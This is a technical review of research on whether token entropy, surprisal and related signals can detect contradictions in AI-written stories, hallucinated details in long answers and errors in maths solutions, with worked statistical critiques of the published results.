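Average surprisal and entropy should nearly match over a long text sampled from the measured distribution. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) proved this in *LLM Probability Concentration* and checked it on text from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the difference disappeared as the outputs grew longer. A perplexity of 1.89 implies an average surprisal of 0.92 bits, which is 0.23 bits below the reported entropy. Thousands of stories contain far too many tokens for chance to explain this difference.

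Li and colleagues give two formulas for perplexity, the standard one and the average of 1/p, but using the second can't explain the low figure. If the model samples from the measured distribution, the expected value of 1/p at a position equals the number of tokens the model could draw there, which is at least 2 to the power of the entropy. The average of 1/p should therefore be at least 2.21. Averaging per-story perplexities would also tend to raise the figure.

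Temperature is a more likely cause. Surprisal would fall below entropy if the researchers measured both signals before applying temperature but the model drew its tokens at a temperature of 0.7. Suppose half the positions in a text have the concentrated distribution A from the earlier examples and half have the more even distribution B, so that the average entropy is 1.23 bits. Tokens drawn at 0.7 would have an average surprisal of 1.01 bits under the original probabilities, which is 18% below the entropy. If the software then applies a top-p of 0.95, average surprisal falls to 0.95 bits, or 23% below the entropy. In the published figures, surprisal is 20% below entropy for the 30B model and 17% below for the 4B model.

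A mismatch of this kind is therefore large enough to explain the discrepancy. The researchers might also have taken entropy and token probability from different stages of sampling, or given short passages more weight in one average than in the other. The project's code repository, *ConStory-Bench*, lists scripts for generating and judging stories and analysing the errors, but none for computing entropy or perplexity.

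The discrepancy doesn't invalidate the comparison between error content and whole text, as long as the team measured both the same way. But it makes the raw values unsafe to reuse, because a developer who set an alarm at 1.28 bits, the average for error content, could be measuring a different quantity from the team's.

If the perplexities follow the standard formula, average surprisal in error content rose by only 0.08 bits for the 4B model and 0.04 bits for the 30B model, while entropy rose by 0.21 and 0.14 bits. If most contradictions came from unlucky draws of improbable tokens, surprisal should have risen more than entropy. This suggests that more tokens were plausible in these passages, but the models still usually generated one with a relatively high probability.

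### From a difference in averages to an alarm

How well an alarm could detect errors from a 12% or 19% difference in entropy depends on how much entropy varies between passages. Li and colleagues call the difference significant, but they report no standard deviation, significance test or AUROC.

A simple model can show what the difference might mean for an alarm. Suppose the average entropy of a passage follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, for erroneous and correct passages. Let Δ be the difference between their means, and assume that correct passages have the whole-text average, since errors are too rare to change it much. If someone picks one passage of each kind at random, the difference between their entropies has a mean of Δ and a standard deviation of σ√2. The chance that the erroneous passage has the higher entropy is therefore

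AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The published differences of 0.2065 and 0.1376 bits then give these results:

| Assumed standard deviation | Model | AUROC | Errors caught if 10% of correct passages raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 bits | Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 19% |
| 0.5 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.58 | 16% |
| 0.3 bits | Qwen3-4B | 0.69 | 28% |
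| 0.3 bits | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.63 | 21% |

This table is only an illustration because its standard deviations are assumptions. They would be realistic if single-token entropies varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 bits, since the mean entropy would then have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits for nine-token passages and 0.3 for 25-token passages. Flagging passages at random would catch 10% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Using entropy catches more than that in all four cases but still misses most errors. An AUROC of 0.9 would require a standard deviation of only 0.11 bits for the 4B model and 0.08 for the 30B model. Even then, many alarms would be false because contradictions are so rare in these stories.

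The averages could also hide a stronger signal. Token entropies don't follow a normal distribution, because a model is almost certain of many tokens and very unsure of a few. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports that, in question answering, the shape and extreme values of the distribution contain information that the mean loses. Averaging could hide a spike at the first wrong word, for example. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) avoids this by separately comparing the tokens at each position in a false span with correct tokens.

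The averages also don't show whether uncertainty rises early enough for a warning. Li and colleagues measured entropy in the erroneous text itself, so their figures would be the same whether or not the text before each contradiction was unusually uncertain.

### Correct details can be uncertain too

Many contradictions in the benchmark involve names, dates, ages, colours and distances. A fiction writer is free to invent these details, so a model may be uncertain about them even when it makes no mistake. When a story first mentions the colour of Dorian's eyes, blue, green and brown are all acceptable, so entropy should be high. The whole-text baseline also includes many sentences that don't require inventing such details.

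This difference in content could produce the published result on its own. Suppose a fifth of the text in the 30B model's stories consists of sentences that state specific details, and these sentences average 1.28 bits of entropy whether the details are right or wrong. If the remaining text averages 1.11 bits, the whole text averages 1.14. Contradictions that occurred only in the detailed sentences would then have about 12% higher entropy than the whole text, even though entropy could not distinguish a wrong detail from a right one. These numbers are invented, but the published tables don't rule them out.

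Li and colleagues also don't specify which sentences they counted as error content. The checker's record of a contradiction includes both the original statement and the one that conflicts with it, and the uncertainty analysis may have used both. If it did, much of the error content would be sentences that were correct when the model wrote them, such as the description of Dorian's eyes as blue before a later sentence called them emerald.

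Specific details can also be more predictable than the rest of a story. *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation* (2022) measured how well an older language model predicted the words in narratives. Average surprisal was 2.12 for mentions of characters and other entities, compared with 4.40 for all other words. One likely reason is that a character's name becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. A fair comparison would need to separate first mentions from later ones.

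High uncertainty in fiction can be a sign of good writing. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) gave 28 models the openings of professionally written stories and compared the real next sentence with one that the model wrote. The human sentences had two to four times the average surprisal of the model-written ones. Much of this difference came from each model's familiarity with its own writing, and the ratio fell to between 1.02 and 1.16 when a separate Llama model scored text from four of the models. But higher surprisal went with slightly better quality scores from an automated judge trained on experts' preferences, with an average rank correlation of 0.07 for human sentences and 0.11 for model-written ones. These correlations are weak, but they run against the idea that uncertain passages in a story are generally faulty,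 and they suggest that an alarm on high entropy could flag a plot twist as readily as a contradiction.

The study lacks a control set of correct passages that match the erroneous ones in content and position. For a wrong age, the controls could be correct ages from stories by the same model, at a similar point in the story and in the sentence, with the same number of tokens and the same number of earlier mentions. If the wrong ages still had higher entropy, the difference would be much harder to explain by subject matter.

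Errors aren't evenly spread within sentences. *HalluEntity* (2025) labelled false and true entities in biographies written by ChatGPT. The error rate was 9% in the first six words of a sentence and 36% in the last six. It also varied by entity type, from 13% for people's names to 36% for numbers. If researchers compare errors with all other words, they could therefore mistake a difference between the start and end of a sentence, or between names and numbers, for a sign of error.

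Another way to create a control is to edit a story that has no errors. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes an automatic method for adding plot holes to existing stories, along with a set of short stories labelled by whether they contain an inconsistency. A researcher could compute the signals for the original and edited versions of the same passage, which would have almost the same subject and position. This would test whether a model assigns a lower probability to contradictions in text it is given. The signals might differ for contradictions that the model generates itself, since those were by definition probable enough for it to generate.

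Li and colleagues have published their prompts, stories and checker results, and anyone can download the two Qwen models. Judging by its averages, the checker reported more than a thousand errors for each model, which should be enough for a matched comparison.

### Where the contradictions occur

For each contradiction, Li and colleagues also recorded the position of the original fact, the position of the conflicting passage and the distance between them, all as percentages of the story's length:

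| Type of contradiction | Original fact | Contradiction | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Rules of the story's world | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Quantities | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Characters' memories | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
| Narrative perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

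All seven average positions are in the first half of the story, and only two are in the 40% to 60% range where the paper describes contradictions as clustering. If the two conflicting passages were placed at random, the later one would be 67% of the way through on average.

This pattern gives another reason to match passages by position. Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a model writes. They tested mainly Llama models, on tasks that included creative stories, and saw similar declines in the Qwen family. If entropy also falls over several thousand words of a Qwen story, passages from the first half will have higher entropy than the whole story, whether or not they contain errors. This difference would be larger if the error content included the original facts, which mostly appear in the first quarter.

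The distances also raise doubts about whether the checker labelled the right passage as the error. The average distance between a fact and its contradiction ignores which comes first. If the contradiction always came second, this distance would equal the difference between their average positions. For names, that difference is 12.8 percentage points, but the average distance is 23.3. For geography, the figures are 18.8 and 31.0. Unless the averages cover different sets of errors, the checker must often have labelled the earlier passage as the contradiction. A study of early warning would need to correct these labels first, because an alarm before the wrong passage would not show whether the signal predicts the real error.

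### Why a distant contradiction may leave no trace

In geographical contradictions, the original fact and the statement contradicting it were on average 31% of the story apart, or about 1,500 words in a story of the 4B model's average length. If the model doesn't use a fact that far back, its next-token distribution will be roughly the same as if the fact had never appeared.

This could happen with Dorian's eyes, which are blue in the sixth paragraph, though in the seventeenth he and his twin, Kael, have "matching emerald eyes". If the text just before this had described Kael's eyes as emerald, and the model did not use the earlier description of Dorian's, it might give "emerald" a probability of 0.95, a surprisal of only 0.07 bits. If the model still gave some weight to the earlier description, it might split its probability equally between "blue" and "emerald", giving an entropy of 1 bit.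 Uncertainty can therefore expose a contradiction when the model partly uses the earlier fact, but not when it does not use the fact and the recent text strongly favours the wrong word.

Entropy can also be high at a contradiction if the model's predictions don't reflect the earlier fact, because many versions of the detail then remain plausible. The entropy would be similar to that of a correct detail on its first mention, so an alarm based on entropy could not separate the two.

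Li and colleagues combined all types of error in their uncertainty figures, so readers can't tell from the figures whether the signal weakens as conflicting passages get farther apart. Analyzing each type separately would help, because shifts in narrative perspective occur on average within 5% of the story's length, while conflicts over geography and dates span about 30%. If the explanation based on forgotten facts is right, entropy should rise less for the distant conflicts in matched comparisons.

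### Follow-up work

No one appears to have repeated the comparison on other models. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up, from a different team that built a system to reduce contradictions on the same benchmark. The system writes one scene at a time, keeps a record of the story so far, and checks each scene against it. An uncertainty monitor gives each sentence a risk score. A high score leads to more checking but doesn't trigger a rewrite by itself.

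With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system averaged 0.13 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 0.55 without the uncertainty monitor. This apparent large benefit comes from a test of only 20 stories, and the totals correspond to roughly one contradiction with the monitor and eight without it. The stories written without the monitor were also more than twice as long, averaging 7,616 words compared with 3,643.

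When the model's probabilities aren't available, the monitor estimates uncertainty from the variety of words and the density of punctuation in each sentence. The experiment therefore tests whether a risk score is useful within a larger system. It doesn't compare the entropy of erroneous and correct passages, so the evidence that entropy is higher in contradictory text still comes from two Qwen models.

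## Predicting factual errors in long answers

Research on factual errors has tested whether uncertainty can pick out individual mistakes, whereas Li and colleagues compared averages in stories. Researchers ask a model for a biography or a detailed explanation, mark its names, dates and other details as true or false, and compute an AUROC for each signal. Entropy and token probability do better than chance on these tests, but they miss most false details unless they also flag many correct ones. The results depend on which words count as possible errors, which model computes the probabilities and how accurate the labels are.

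### Marking false details

In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date may be right and the town wrong, so researchers need labels for parts of sentences.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, produced such labels from "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. They started with biographies from FActScore, a fact-checking project that splits a biography into atomic facts and marks whether the person's Wikipedia page supports each one. The example sentence gives two facts, a true one about the date and a false one about the town. The two facts have the same structure, so the words that differ between them get each fact's label. "March 9, 1941" is labelled true and "Ramos Mejia" false. Neutral words such as "he" and "on" count as true. If no other fact has a matching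 structure, the most informative words get the fact's label. GPT-4o applied these rules after seeing two worked examples, and the team checked and corrected its output.

The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and 18,785 labelled "entities", of which 15% are hallucinated. Even commas and words like "is" count as entities, so a signal's measured accuracy can depend partly on text that nobody would fact-check.

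Yeh and colleagues don't report how often independent annotators agreed with their labels. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) compared FActScore's automatic checker with human judgements on 100 claims from another model's biographies. The checker was right on 77.2% of them.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, checked entities instead of atomic facts. They gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet, which extracted people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations and searched the web for each one. It labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", and they treated the last two as hallucinated. They discarded any extracted text that didn't match the answer word for word, because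 the labelling model sometimes invented passages. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer.

To check the labels, the team had a person independently search for evidence on 50 of them, and that person agreed with 84%. The team also inserted 904 errors into 100 passages adapted from Wikipedia, and the labelling system found 729 (80.6%). It missed the other 175 because it never extracted them as details to check, so in the main experiment such errors would be left out of the test rather than marked as true. The system also wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered details as hallucinated.

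Some false statements contain no false entity. The claim that someone was "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" could be wrong even though the academy exists. In such cases Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase. The extracted spans had a median length of five tokens, but 10% had 13 or more.

### Raw uncertainty on ChatGPT's biographies

Yeh and colleagues used Llama3-8B to score the HalluEntity biographies. They computed the surprisal and entropy of each token, then averaged each measure over the tokens in each entity. Both measures had an AUROC of 0.57.

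The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random scores would give an area of about 0.15, the base rate of errors. Surprisal reached 0.17 and entropy 0.18, so flagging high scores on either measure was only slightly more precise than flagging at random.

An average biography has 120 entities, about 18 of them false. At the threshold that best balances precision and recall, the entropy alarm would flag about 93 entities and catch 15 or 16 of the errors. But flagging all 120 would catch every error and be almost as precise.

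Word position partly explains this. Llama's surprisal was high at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible, and fell as the sentence went on. Because errors were more common near the end, surprisal raised many false alarms early in sentences and missed many errors later. According to *HalluEntity*, the journal version of the study, entropy made similar mistakes across types of word.

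Larger scoring models did not help. Across 17 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 for surprisal and from 0.54 to 0.66 for entropy. Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters, did best on both. Llama3-70B had almost the same results as Llama3-8B.

### Does it matter that another model wrote the text?

None of the 17 scoring models wrote the biographies, so the test did not directly measure whether ChatGPT was uncertain when it made an error. If ChatGPT spread its probability over many possible birthplaces, the test had no record of it.

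Fadeeva and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring biases the results, because the given text can differ greatly from what the scoring model would have written. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) defend it in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*. They expect a sufficiently powerful model to give false statements a low probability because they conflict with what it learned in training, and they blame earlier poor results on simple averaging over all the words in a sentence.

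Fadeeva and colleagues tested models on their own text. They asked for biographies of 100 famous people, split the answers into claims, and used FActScore's automatic labels to mark each claim. For each claim, they computed the perplexity and the highest entropy of any token:

| Model scoring its own biographies | AUROC of perplexity | AUROC of highest entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.60 |
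| Vicuna 13B | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13B | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.53 | 0.53 |

These figures are about as low as those on HalluEntity. GPT-3.5 is the most relevant comparison because it also wrote the HalluEntity biographies, and it did no better on its own text than Llama3-8B did on HalluEntity. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different people and units of text, and OpenAI's interface returned only five candidates per token. Even so, the use of another model's probabilities is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor results on HalluEntity.

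Noisy labels may partly explain why entropy's AUROC is not higher. On the 100 Vicuna claims that people had checked, it was 0.69 against the human labels and 0.65 against FActScore's. The claims also contain words that don't affect whether they are true, and several researchers have tried to remove the uncertainty from such words.

### Removing uncertainty about topic and wording

Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives the next word a probability of 0.30 for "painting", 0.10 for "art", 0.15 for "acting", 0.05 for "sculpture" and 0.40 for "1954". If it writes "painting", the surprisal is 1.74 bits and the entropy is 2.01 bits. Much of this uncertainty is harmless, because a sentence about the year could be just as true as one about the subject, and "art" may mean the same as "painting" here. Only the probabilities of "acting" and "sculpture" suggest that the model may have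 the subject wrong.

Fadeeva and colleagues designed claim-conditioned probability (CCP) to measure only this last kind of uncertainty. For each word, their program takes the ten most probable alternatives and puts each into the sentence in turn. A small language-inference model then compares the new text with the original. If the new text implies the original, the program counts the alternative as having the same meaning. If it contradicts the original, the alternative counts as a rival answer to the same question. Otherwise the program treats it as a change of topic and ignores it. The score is

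CCP = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(rival answers))

where each P is the total probability of the alternatives in that group, and the written word belongs to the first group. For "painting", CCP is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, compared with a raw probability of 0.30. The program sets CCP to 1 for function words such as "of", multiplies the values for all the words in a claim, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the claim's uncertainty.

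CCP had a higher AUROC than perplexity and entropy for all four models writing in English. It reached 0.66 for Mistral and Vicuna, 0.71 for Jais and 0.58 for GPT-3.5. On the 100 claims that people had checked, it reached 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore, which has access to Wikipedia. With so small a sample, this difference is only weak evidence that a model's own probabilities could compete with an external check. CCP added 3–8% to the running time, not counting the time spent splitting the answer into claims.

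All the methods became less accurate as the test included more sentences from each biography. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. If so, an AUROC measured on opening sentences would overstate how well a method detects errors in a long answer.

CCP lost most of its advantage on HalluEntity, where its AUROC of 0.57 matched that of raw entropy. Its area under the precision-recall curve was better, at 0.25, so some errors were among its highest scores. But the threshold that best balanced precision and recall flagged every entity. One possible reason is that the scoring model produced no rival answers for many false entities, which would give them the same score as true ones. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores over short entities instead of multiplying them over claims, and they used a smaller language-inference model.

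### Weighting tokens by relevance

Raw averages also give every token the same weight, however little it contributes to the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the answer "density of an object", in which "of" can have a very high surprisal. In OPT-13B's answers to questions about short passages, tokens with little relevance to the meaning accounted for most of the total surprisal.

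Their method, SAR, deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning changes. If g is the similarity between two texts, from 0 to 1, the relevance of token i is

R_i = 1 − g(full text, text without token i)

The program divides each relevance by the total for the answer and uses the result as the token's weight:

SAR = Σ s_i × R_i / (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N)

Suppose the four words in "density of an object" have surprisals of 0.5, 3.0, 0.4 and 0.6 bits, so "of" accounts for two thirds of the total. If SAR gives the words weights of 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.30, the score is 0.65 bits, and "of" accounts for less than a quarter of it.

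In Duan and colleagues' tests on short questions, this weighting had little effect. Its average AUROC across four models and two question sets was 0.678, compared with 0.675 for total surprisal and 0.644 for length-adjusted surprisal. Their larger gains came from also comparing several sampled answers, which doesn't score individual tokens.

SAR did better on HalluEntity, with an AUROC of 0.67. It raised few false alarms but missed many false names, because deleting one token from a name often leaves the meaning intact. Deleting "Cruz" from a sentence about the mayor of Santa Cruz barely changes its meaning, so SAR gives "Cruz" little weight even if the town is wrong. SAR also compares complete sentences, so a live monitor would have to wait for the sentence to end.

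### Following doubt from one mention to the next

Repeated phrases tend to become more probable, which can also hide false details. Zhang and colleagues describe a biography of the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto that falsely says she competed at the 2012 Summer Olympics. The first "2012" had a fairly low probability, but when the phrase came up again two sentences later, its probability was much higher. An alarm based on token probability might therefore flag the first mention and miss the second.

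Zhang and colleagues' method, Focus, begins with a score for each token that combines surprisal with the effective number of options:

h_i = s_i + 2^(H_i), with H_i in bits

The second term grows quickly. It is 2 at an entropy of 1 bit and 32 at 5 bits, so it usually dominates where the model is very uncertain. Focus then makes three changes:

- It ignores everything except keywords, which are nouns and named entities such as people, places and dates.
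- It adds part of the scores of earlier keywords to each new one, based on how strongly the scoring model's attention mechanism connects them.
- It adjusts the probabilities for the type of entity and for how common each word is.

The formula for passing scores forward is

ĥ_i = h_i + γ(w_i1 ĥ_1 + w_i2 ĥ_2 + … )

where the sum covers earlier keywords, the weights w come from the attention mechanism and add up to 1, and γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the first "2012" has a score of 6 and the second has a score of only 1.2 by itself. If 80% of the second one's weight goes to the first, the rest goes to keywords that score 2, and γ is 0.9, its final score is 1.2 + 0.9 × 5.2, or about 5.9. The repeated error now looks almost as suspicious as the original.

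The adjustment for entity type deals with the same problem as CCP. After "Caquatto was born in", the model might continue with a town or a year, so even the correct year, 1992, has a low probability. Zhang and colleagues insert the type of entity, such as a date, before the name or number and run the scoring model again. In their example, the three most probable continuations then all relate to dates. Models also tend to give rare words too little probability, so Zhang and colleagues multiply each token's probability by a measure of its rarity in a million documents and rescale the results to add up to 1.

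Focus was the most accurate of the five scores on HalluEntity, with Llama3-8B computing the probabilities:

| Score | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision at best threshold | Recall at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% |

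In an average biography, Focus would flag about 31 of the 120 entities, and about 12 of those would be false. Yeh and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to measure precision and recall, so results on new biographies would probably be somewhat worse.

Part of Focus's advantage comes from identifying the kinds of words that can be wrong. In HalluEntity, nouns, proper nouns and numbers make up about 40% of the words, and about a third of them belong to false entities. Based on the published rates, flagging all of these words regardless of probability would give an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for single words. This isn't directly comparable with the results for entities, but it suggests that a word's type is at least as useful as its entropy. Focus did much less well at telling true names from false ones. In a biography of the American actress Taral Hicks, it gave high scores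 to "American" and to the film title "A Bronx Tale", both correct.

Passing scores forward can also raise the scores of later keywords when the model is no less certain about them. If every keyword had a base score of 2 and gave equal weight to all earlier keywords, the second would score 3.8 and the third 4.6. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus missed fewer errors later in sentences but raised more false alarms there.

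### Models' own long answers

Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B write long answers and computed the signals with the same model that wrote each answer. They scored only the details that Claude had extracted, which excluded tokens such as commas. The test prompts came from LongFact, a set of requests for factual detail, and LongFact++, a larger set that the team built with more biographies, citations and court cases. They added an instruction to include as many names, dates and numbers as possible, to give the models more chances to make mistakes. They also used medical questions from HealthBench.

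They scored each detail by the highest value of any token in it. They use "perplexity" to mean 1/p for a single token, where p is the token's probability, so a detail's score depends only on its least probable token.

They compared the two token signals with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated samples. For each detail, the model wrote ten alternative continuations from the point just before it. The researchers also trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activations. These are the AUROCs:

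| Prompts | Model | Least probable token | Highest entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| LongFact++ | 8B | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.708 | 0.868 | 0.904 |
| LongFact++ | 70B | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.676 | 0.894 | 0.927 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.651 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
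| HealthBench | 70B | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |

Entropy and token probability did considerably better here than on HalluEntity, at least outside medicine. Obeso and colleagues changed the scoring model, the unit of text and the way of combining tokens at once, so their results don't show which change helped most. Semantic entropy needed ten extra samples for every detail, but its AUROC was not clearly higher than that of the token signals in any of the six rows.

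Detectors with these AUROCs still miss many errors. At a threshold where 10% of correct details raised an alarm, entropy caught 30% of the false details in the 70B model's LongFact answers, and the probe with adapters caught 72%. If 100 of 1,000 details were false, the entropy alarm would catch 30 of them and raise 90 false alarms, for a precision of 25%. The probe would catch 72 with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of 44%.

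Results on short questions overstate how well entropy predicts errors in long answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one answer each, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.938 for the 8B model and 0.842 for the 70B model. However, Obeso and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. This removed the questions it sometimes got right, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. The gap between short and long answers therefore reflects both the length of the text and the choice of questions.

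Asking each model whether a sentence in its own answer contained a hallucination was not a reliable alternative for long answers. The AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia.

### Why the probes did better

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it gradually turns into the next-token distribution. The linear probe takes the hidden state h from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes

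probability of hallucination = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The hidden state can contain information that has no effect on which token comes next. For example, it could reflect how familiar a person's name is even when the model is almost certain which name to write. The adapters are small sets of extra weights that Obeso and colleagues trained inside the model. They improve detection but can also change what the model writes, unless the training penalises such changes.

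The other major difference is that the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while entropy and token probability used no labels. A probe can learn that citations are often wrong and that function words rarely matter. Focus uses its list of keywords to similar effect. Obeso and colleagues did not include a classifier trained on the same labels but given only entropy, token probability and the type of word, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from the hidden states.

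Errors in the labels could also favour the probes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 extracted details are false, and Claude marks all of them as hallucinated along with 15.8% of the correct ones. Then 126 of the 326 marked details are correct. A detector that separated true from false perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.81 against these labels, because it could not tell those 126 from the other correct details. With 400 false details, its AUROC would be 0.90. Some probes scored above 0.90. Claude may make fewer mistakes on real answers than on the test passages, but the probes may also have learned which correct details it tends to mark as hallucinated, such as obscure ones that are hard to find online. Replacing Claude Sonnet's labels with those of the larger Claude Opus for 224 answers raised the AUROCs by about 0.01, although two closely related models could make the same mistakes.

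The probes also provide evidence on whether the scoring model needs to be the one that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes for five models, including Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, and tested each on answers from the other four. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own answers, so probes on hidden states work almost as well on text another model wrote. This may not hold for entropy, which the team did not test across models and reported only for the two Llama models.

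Work published in 2026 mostly uses token signals as a comparison for other methods. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey from November 2026, describes scores based on the model's probability distribution as the usual baselines. The detection system in *Features as Rewards* (2026) consists entirely of probes. It finds entities as the model writes, whereas Yeh, Obeso and their colleagues marked them before scoring them. One probe predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and another predicts whether the entity is hallucinated.

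## Predicting errors in mathematics, code and transcription

A computer can check a maths answer against a key and run a program on test cases. Researchers on these tasks don't need a web search or a human judge to decide whether a response is right, so they avoid much of the label noise found in work on biographies. Finding the exact token where a solution goes wrong is still difficult, and many studies score only complete responses.

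### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REWIND*, use entropy to choose where a model should rewrite a solution. They first tested whether entropy separates right solutions from wrong ones on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics, wrote 20 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 1. The team computed entropy over the full vocabulary, before any sampling adjustments, and scored each solution in three ways:

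| Score (in nats) | Average for correct solutions | Average for incorrect solutions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy of all tokens | 0.177 | 0.371 | 0.746 |
| Largest rise from one token to the next | 1.912 | 2.655 | 0.724 |
| Highest entropy of any token | 3.147 | 3.787 | 0.677 |

Mean entropy was about twice as high in incorrect solutions (0.54 bits against 0.26).

The AUROC of 0.746 comes mostly from comparing solutions to different problems, so part of it may reflect problem difficulty. If a model always solved an easy problem with a mean entropy of 0.1 nats and always failed a hard one with 0.4, entropy would separate right from wrong perfectly but might be useless for choosing between two attempts at the same problem. Ding and colleagues therefore also compared right and wrong solutions within each problem, which holds difficulty constant. Of the 463 problems for which the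 model produced both, the wrong solutions had higher mean entropy in 88.12%. The average increase was 112% and the median was 84%.

The 88% figure is much higher than the AUROC, but it compares averages of several solutions, which vary less than single ones. For example, if the entropies of right and wrong solutions to a problem were normally distributed with the same spread, and a single wrong solution had higher entropy than a single right one 75% of the time, the average of three wrong solutions would be higher than the average of three right ones 88% of the time. A monitor usually has to work from a single response, so the AUROC is a better guide to how well it would perform.

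The high temperature may have made errors easier to detect. The model solved 48% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 67% at 0.25, which suggests that many of its errors at 1 came from sampling improbable tokens. This happens most often where entropy is high. The errors that remain at a lower temperature could be harder to detect.

Wrong solutions also had lower entropy on problems the model rarely solved than on problems it usually solved. Ding and colleagues suggest that high entropy may therefore identify errors that a second attempt could correct. The same pattern means that a fixed entropy threshold is most likely to miss errors on problems the model rarely solves.

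All these figures are for finished solutions. MATH500 does not label the first wrong token, so the extra entropy could come before the mistake, at the mistake or in the confused text after it.

### Tokens where the reasoning can fork

A solution's highest token entropy was a weaker signal of error than its mean entropy, probably because correct solutions also contain very uncertain tokens. On average, the most uncertain token in a correct solution had the entropy of a choice among 23 equally likely options.

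Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672 (0.97 bits, if the team used natural logarithms). The words with the highest average entropy often connected steps or changed the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Word endings and parts of formulas had the lowest. The team calls the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often determine which route the reasoning takes.

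For example, a model solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 might be equally likely to factorise the equation or use the quadratic formula. The entropy at that choice would be 1 bit, although both routes lead to the right answers, 2 and 3. The model could then wrongly factorise the left side as (x − 2)(x + 3), with an entropy close to zero at the incorrect plus sign.

To test how much the forks matter, Wang and colleagues changed the temperature separately for tokens above the 0.672 threshold and for the rest. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the text into nonsense. The model therefore seems to benefit from some randomness at the forks. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often a fork led to an error, but an alarm set at their threshold would go off about 2,000 times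 in a 10,000-token solution.

### Longer responses are more often wrong

Comparing solutions to the same problem controls for difficulty but not for length. In *ShorterBetter* (2025), two small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten responses to each of 150 maths problems. Among problems with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for the 1.5B model and 5,910 tokens longer for the 7B model.

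Length alone can predict errors very well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500 for eight models. Ding and colleagues found an AUROC of only 0.746 for mean entropy on the same benchmark. They used a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but counting tokens might have worked as well as entropy in their experiment.

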